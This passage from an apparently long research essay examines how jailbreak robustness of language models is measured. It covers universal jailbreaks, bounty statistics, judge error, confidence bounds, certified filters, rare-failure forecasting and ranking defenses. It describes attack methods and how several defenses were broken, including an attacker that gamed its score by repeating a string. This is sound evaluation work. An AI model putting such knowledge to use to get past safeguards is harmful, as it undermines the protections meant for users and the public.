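Cunningham and colleagues call the last system production-grade. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. They describe it as the most robust of the four, with 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the original design.

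The numbers are too small to establish that ranking. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal attacks. They would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal attacks about a third of the time. This calculation treats discoveries as independent and ignores changes to the questions and prizes, but it shows that we can conclude little from a count of zero in a test of this size.

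The statistical case is stronger for the system with two exchange classifiers, because at the original rate the chance of finding no universal attack in 569,000 queries is only about 4%. The bounty result was a fair measure of what those participants could do, but expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Universal jailbreaks in deployed systems

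In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming work, Davies (2025) described a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. He reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. The time this took depended greatly on the subject. For one model, it took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied between different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed most of the progress against jailbreaks to companies' work on specific safeguards rather than to more intelligent models.

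A jailbreak can therefore be universal for one subject and fail on another. A system card may correctly describe a model as robust on biological weapons even while people online post its harmful answers on other subjects.

AISI's more recent work has not found a model that resists every attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026, works even against the best-defended systems. Later that year, The Indian Express reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, an undated article on the Russian media platform МирТесен, attributes to AISI the claim that universal jailbreaks let GPT-5.6 Sol find security flaws in other people's code and exploit them on its own. The article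 is second-hand and too weak a source to settle the matter.

Averaging over attempts can make a group of models look much safer than counting how many of them were broken. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour came from a separate attempt, the success rate was about 3.4%, yet all 22 models were vulnerable. These figures don't show whether any of the attacks was universal.

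### What counts as universal

A literally universal attack works on every request, so whether one is found depends on how many requests are tested. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working on each request has a 43% chance of working on all eight requests in a short test, but only a 0.5% chance of working on all 50 in a longer one. A developer could therefore make "no universal jailbreak found" easier to achieve by adding requests, even though the attack would be just as useful to a criminal.

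Researchers also disagree about how much of the list an attack must cover. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, which Cunningham and colleagues paraphrase as a majority. By the majority standard, the high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' production system was a universal jailbreak, since it yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions. Their statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak is correct only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight.

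One solution is to report how much of the list the best attack covers. For a chosen success rate $\tau$ and a list of $n$ requests, that share is

$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{x:\ p(x,a)\ge\tau\}\big|.$$

Readers can then apply their own standard. A result of six out of eight is clearly more worrying than one out of eight, although neither attack is literally universal.

The result also depends on how much detail an answer needs to count as a success. In the bounty program for the prototype, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, but none had answers to more than five with full detail. Some of the successes at the lower threshold weren't dangerous, because participants had rephrased the questions until they were nearly innocent or got the model to write such long answers that some of the text matched the checklist.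 A low threshold can therefore exaggerate the danger, while a high one can miss answers that a capable attacker could complete from other sources.

Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, with and without two attacks of the kind that had evaded the original classifiers. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attack that gets past the filters on every request is much less useful as a universal jailbreak if it leaves the model unable to do the science. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might do less damage.

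Researchers also disagree about how much a person may adapt the attack to each request. Anthropic called one of the demo's jailbreaks borderline because it needed significant changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last one. A person must already know the parts they supply, so this attack would be of little use to the novices that Sharma and colleagues worry about.

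Adaptation by a program is different, because a novice can run the program without understanding it. Sharma and colleagues' definition explicitly allows automated approaches. A trained attacker that writes a new prompt for each request could therefore count as one universal jailbreak, and so could a search procedure that succeeds on nearly all requests. If so, $M$ should be a maximum over attack procedures instead of fixed texts, and the gap between $M$ and $R$ becomes much smaller. A claim that no universal jailbreak exists would then cover far more than pasted templates, and supporting it would require tests with automated attackers.

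### The case for the average

The average success rate is statistically much more stable than whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak. With 200 independent requests and a success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. But a single clever participant can be the difference between finding a universal jailbreak and finding none. If Anthropic had ended its demo after five days, it would have reported that nobody could answer all eight questions.

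The average success rate also reflects partial improvements. A new safeguard might lower it from 40% to 30% without changing the result of a yes-or-no test for a universal jailbreak. Developers need to see such differences to choose between versions of a defense. The average also makes models easier to compare, provided the requests, budget and judge stay the same, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether someone happened to find one exceptional attack.

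But a stable average can be a poor measure of the danger. Adding requests that the defender always refuses lowers the average without making the defender safer on the other requests. The choice of questions matters even within one subject. In Anthropic's bounty program for the prototype, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The average also doesn't distinguish a hundred unrelated weaknesses from one attack that exposes everything, as attack D showed.

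A tester can calculate all of these summaries from a table of how each attack performs on each request, but most searches don't fill in the whole table. They stop when an attack succeeds on the request it was developed for, so the tester never learns whether it works on the others. Running each successful attack once on every other request would reveal most of the reusable ones. For 100 successful attacks and 100 requests, that takes about 10,000 runs, often fewer than the original search needed. Repeating the few attacks that work on the most requests would then show how reliable they are.

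## What an estimate says about the true worst case

Any summary a tester reports is based on attacks that somebody has found. The true worst case is usually higher, because better attacks may exist. But mistakes in judging, or in choosing which results to report, can push an estimate above the true worst case.

### The lower bound

Suppose a tester finishes searching with one attacker, $\hat\pi$, that stays within the threat model and the budget. With harm-only scoring, the defender's exploitability is $E=\max_{\pi}F(\pi,d)$, where the maximum is over all attackers that the threat model and budget allow.

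1. Since $\hat\pi$ is one of those attackers, $F(\hat\pi,d)\le E$.
2. The tester runs $\hat\pi$ on $n$ new attempts, with requests drawn at random, and a judge who makes no mistakes counts $S$ successes. Each attempt succeeds with probability $F(\hat\pi,d)$, so the expected value of $S/n$ is $F(\hat\pi,d)$, which is at most $E$.

A single test can still come out high by luck, so the tester should also report a lower confidence limit. A method that puts this limit below $F(\hat\pi,d)$ in 95% of tests also puts it below $E$ in at least 95% of tests. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the limit is about 25%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the defender's exploitability is at least about 25%, even if the attacker was weak.

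### Where the error comes from

Let $E_C$ be the highest success rate that any attacker in the class searched could achieve, such as the class of single-message attacks. $F$ is the true success rate of the attacker that the tester found, $J$ is the rate that the judge would record on average, and $\hat E$ is the rate in the actual test. Then

$$E-\hat E=(E-E_C)+(E_C-F)+(F-J)+(J-\hat E).$$

| Difference | Cause | Can a tester measure it? |
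|---|---|---|
| $E-E_C$ | Attacks outside the class searched | Only a minimum, by trying other classes |
| $E_C-F$ | Imperfect optimization | Only a minimum, unless somebody knows the best attack |
| $F-J$ | Judge error | Yes, with enough human labels |
| $J-\hat E$ | Sampling error | Its likely size, from the number of attempts |

Missing classes and imperfect optimization can only make the estimate too low. Judge error and sampling error can move it in either direction.

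In practice, it is hard to tell whether an evaluation missed a class of attacks or imperfectly optimized the ones it tried. Human attackers using conversations succeeded on far more requests against the circuit-breaker defense RR than six single-message attacks had, so single messages seemed to be too limited. But Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with single messages, so at least part of the gap was probably due to imperfect optimization.

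In a cleaner example from poker, the simple attacker LBR won far less from Slumbot when it could bet in every round than when it had to call through the first two. The unrestricted version could have made the same choices as the restricted one, so imperfect optimization reduced its winnings by at least 3.2 big blinds per hand. Timbers and colleagues point out that allowing more bets also lowered LBR's winnings in other results.

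### Judge error

A judge overstates the success rate when its false alarms outnumber its missed successes. If FNR is the share of real successes that the judge misses, then

$$J-F=\text{FPR}\,(1-F)-\text{FNR}\cdot F,$$

which is positive whenever $F<\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR})$. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, the judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless answers and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. With those error rates, it would overstate the success of any attack whose true rate is below about 39%.

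The tester can rearrange the formula to correct a measured rate:

$$F=\frac{J-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}.$$

A measured rate of 70% then becomes 80%, while a measured rate of 10% becomes 0.6%. The second correction is very uncertain because the false-positive rate, estimated from only 157 harmless answers, could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. That puts the true success rate between zero and about 6%. A tester needs many more human labels to show that a defender fails only a few percent of the time than to show that it fails often.

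A judge's error rates on one attack may not apply to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels to check automated judges on five attacks and four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. For plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of answers from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. Those are the answers that count towards an attack success rate, but the sample leaves out most of the obvious refusals, so accuracy over all answers would be higher.

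In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people considered harmful, it had the lowest. Best-of-N gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests that the attack never breaks. (Hughes and colleagues avoided this in their own best-of-N tests by checking every apparent success by hand.)

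An attacker that trains on a score can cause errors more directly. One attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against the StruQ defense learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the attacker got a high score that revealed little about the defense.

Using several judges doesn't reliably correct for their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that on some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. People should therefore label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, separately for each combination of attack and defender.

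### Choosing the best attack

Suppose a tester trains 50 attackers, each with a true success rate of 20%, and gives each of them 100 attempts. By chance, the best of them will probably score about 29%. If $X_j$ is attacker $j$'s measured rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j X_j\big]\ \ge\ \max_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j],$$

because the highest measured rate is always at least as high as the measured rate of the attacker that is really best. Without judge error, the right-hand side is a valid lower bound on exploitability, but the left-hand side may exceed the true worst case.

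The tester can fix this by choosing the attacker on one set of attempts and measuring it on another. In the example, the winner would average 20% on the new attempts. If new attempts are impractical, the tester can instead make the confidence limit stricter to allow for the number of attackers. With 50 attackers, each would get a 99.9% limit instead of a 95% limit. For a winner that scored 29%, the stricter limit is about 15%, which is valid but less informative than a new measurement.

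The same bias affects individual prompts. If 1,000 prompts each work 1% of the time and the tester tries each one once, about ten will succeed. Each of those ten has a measured success rate of 100% and a true rate of 1%. The tester can say that a search with 1,000 tries got the model to comply with the request, but not that the search found a reliable attack.

### No success in 300 tries

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance equal to 5%:

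$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If an attack fails 300 times in a row ($n=300$), the limit is 0.99%, so its success rate is probably below 1%. That may not be reassuring, because an attacker who can try 100 times would probably succeed at least once if the rate is 1%.

The bound is also weaker in two common situations. If the 300 attempts consist of ten attempts at each of 30 requests, the tester has sampled only 30 requests, and as many as 9.5% of the requests in the wider collection could be easy to break. If the judge misses half of all successes, the bound doubles to about 2%.

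The result gives no limit for attacks that nobody tried. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The rewordings were not meant as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording, but 19% of the time with one rewording. Three hundred tries of the original would almost certainly produce no harmful answer. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, but judge error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

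A tester with access to a model's weights can use importance sampling to estimate failure rates well below 1% on a single prompt. The tester samples answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

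Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on events as rare as 1 in a billion and compared the estimates with reference probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. Most of these events were much simpler than a harmful answer. The estimate can also be far off if the altered copy rarely fails in the same ways as the original. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt would reduce only the sampling error, and a different prompt could still work much better.

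### If a strong attacker fails

It is tempting to reason that a strong attacker failed, so the model is safe. This requires several assumptions.

The attacker has to be strong against this particular defender, and success against other defenders doesn't guarantee that. Researchers learned this from image classifiers. The standard attack computes the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the classifier's output, and then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely. Some defenses stopped this attack by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many of these defenses were still vulnerable to attacks designed to get around the masking.

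For example, suppose a classifier changes its answer when a pixel's brightness reaches 0.45, and the pixel is at 0.42. A defense rounds brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Small changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack leaves the pixel unchanged. But an attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient will increase the brightness to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the answer. The defense hid the direction in which to search without removing the weakness.

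Researchers have developed checks for such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists common mistakes in testing defenses, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six measurements of the optimization process that can show when a gradient attack has failed for technical reasons. Attacks on language models can fail in similar ways. A GCG search that minimizes the wrong loss, or a reinforcement-learning attacker whose attempts all earn zero reward, may fail even against a very weak defender.

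Even an attacker that works well may be searching the wrong class of attacks. For example, the defender may resist every single-message attack but fail in a long conversation. The tester also has to assume that the judge recognized the successful attacks, and that the remaining failure rate is acceptable. A failure rate of one in a million can be acceptable for rude jokes but not for an agent that makes a billion bank transfers.

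Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can't prove a defense robust and can at most fail to prove it broken. This is right for tests that search for attacks, but some failed searches provide much better evidence than others.

### Making a failed attack more informative

One way to test an attacker is to plant a weakness and see whether the attacker finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this for image classifiers. The tester builds a copy of the defense that is as similar as possible but has a known adversarial example, then runs the same attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original is weak evidence that the original is robust.

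To test an attacker, a tester could plant weaknesses in copies of a language model by fine-tuning them to comply with requests that use certain disguises. If the attacker found all of 20 planted weaknesses, we could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of weaknesses of that kind, since $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$. Making the planted weaknesses realistic is difficult. No search could find a weakness triggered only by a random 20-character password, and almost any search would find a weakness to role play. Natural weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones, so missing a planted weakness counts against an attacker more than finding one counts in its favour.

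The tester can also give the attacker more access than a real adversary would have, such as the weights, the filter's scores or a description of the defense. An upper bound for the attacker with more access would also apply to real adversaries. But in practice a search with more options can do worse, as with LBR's extra bets, so the tester should also run the attack without the extra access.

Using several methods helps if they miss different weaknesses. Their overlap also gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose one method breaks 40 requests, another breaks 30, and 20 requests are in both sets. The second method broke half of the requests that the first one did. If its 30 are also half of all breakable requests, there are about 60 in total, and the two methods together found 50 of them. Usually, both methods find the easy requests and miss the hard ones, so the true total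 is probably higher than 60. The estimate leaves out weaknesses that neither method can find.

A plateau, where a larger budget no longer raises the success rate, is another encouraging sign, but it shows only that this method has stopped improving, not that it has reached the maximum. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores were uniformly low until midway through training, when it found a few attacks that partly worked. It then quickly refined them into one that defeated the defense. A tester who stopped during the flat period would have reported a strong defense.

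### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful answer, which may be tiny, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

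Suppose the line puts $p$ at $10^{-4}$ for the worst prompt in 100 and $10^{-3}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. This gives $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues removed this limitation with importance sampling and also obtained accurate predictions. But they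 split their 7,725 reworded prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both the set they tested and the set they predicted.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. If one prompt in 10,000 is especially dangerous, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts from users will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the line describes only the less dangerous prompts.

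Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. This may help developers, but not a tester whose defender is already frozen.

Adversaries are a more serious problem for forecasts because they look for the rare kind of prompt on purpose. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, so their forecasts estimate what will happen as people send more prompts of the same kind. But exploitability depends on the best prompt an attacker can find, which may never occur in ordinary use.

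### Certified upper bounds

A proof can sometimes limit what every attack in a class can achieve, including attacks that nobody has tried. The simplest case is a small, finite class, such as a threat model that allows only 1,000 fixed templates, because a tester can try them all. To show with 95% confidence that no template succeeds more than 1% of the time, the tester needs 299 attempts without a success for each, or about 300,000 in total. Testing 1,000 templates doesn't require more attempts per template than testing one, because any template with a success rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of failing all 299 of its own attempts.

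Nobody could try every possible GCG suffix, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. But a filter can provide a guarantee without trying them, using a method called erase-and-check:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20.
2. It blocks the prompt if any of these 21 versions looks harmful.
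3. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request.
4. Any request that the filter recognizes on its own is therefore blocked with every such suffix.

If the filter misses 5% of plain harmful requests, no suffix attack of this length can get more than 5% of them past it. This upper bound is subject only to sampling error in the 5%.

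The guarantee does not hold if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, because the versions the filter checks then don't include the original request. The number of checks grows quickly as the filter covers more kinds of change. If the attacker could insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt and the result had 100 tokens, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the filter would block 19% of harmless prompts.

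The underlying difficulty is that nobody has precisely defined all the ways to ask for the same thing. In image classification, a threat model can limit how much each pixel changes, and a proof can cover every image within that limit. In text, two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common, so a limit on how many tokens change leaves out most of the attacks people use.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about the attacker. The title of the MELON paper describes the method as a "provable defense", but Nasr and colleagues broke it in most of their scenarios. They note that MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing its hidden dummy prompt.

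### Ranking defenders

A developer choosing between two defenses needs to know which is less exploitable, but not necessarily by how much. If a lower bound on the exploitability of defense A is higher than an upper bound on that of defense B, then A is certainly more exploitable. Without upper bounds, ranking them requires an assumption about how close the attacker came to the worst case against each.

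Let $r_A$ be the share of A's exploitability that the attacker found, so that its success rate is $L_A=r_AE_A$, and define $r_B$ and $L_B$ in the same way. Then

$$E_A>E_B\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\frac{L_A}{L_B}>\frac{r_A}{r_B}.$$

If the attacker succeeded 60% of the time against A and 20% against B, A is more exploitable than B unless the attacker found at least three times as large a share of A's exploitability as of B's. Both estimates could be much too low without affecting the order. In limit hold'em, LBR found 99% of the exploitability of a program that always calls and only 65% of a random player's, but it still ranked them correctly because the random player was much more exploitable.

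Small differences between defenses need much stronger evidence than large ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked like the better defense under Shah and colleagues' fixed attacks, but ACT looked better under their trained attackers. A ranking is more convincing if different kinds of attacker produce the same ranking, and if each defender faced the same requests, budget and number of fresh attackers. Judge error also has to be similar for both defenders, or the tester has to correct for it separately in each case.

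A ranking may also hold only for the budgets tested. When Angell and colleagues sent plain harmful requests repeatedly, Llama 3.1 8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer of them than Qwen2.5 7B did. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.
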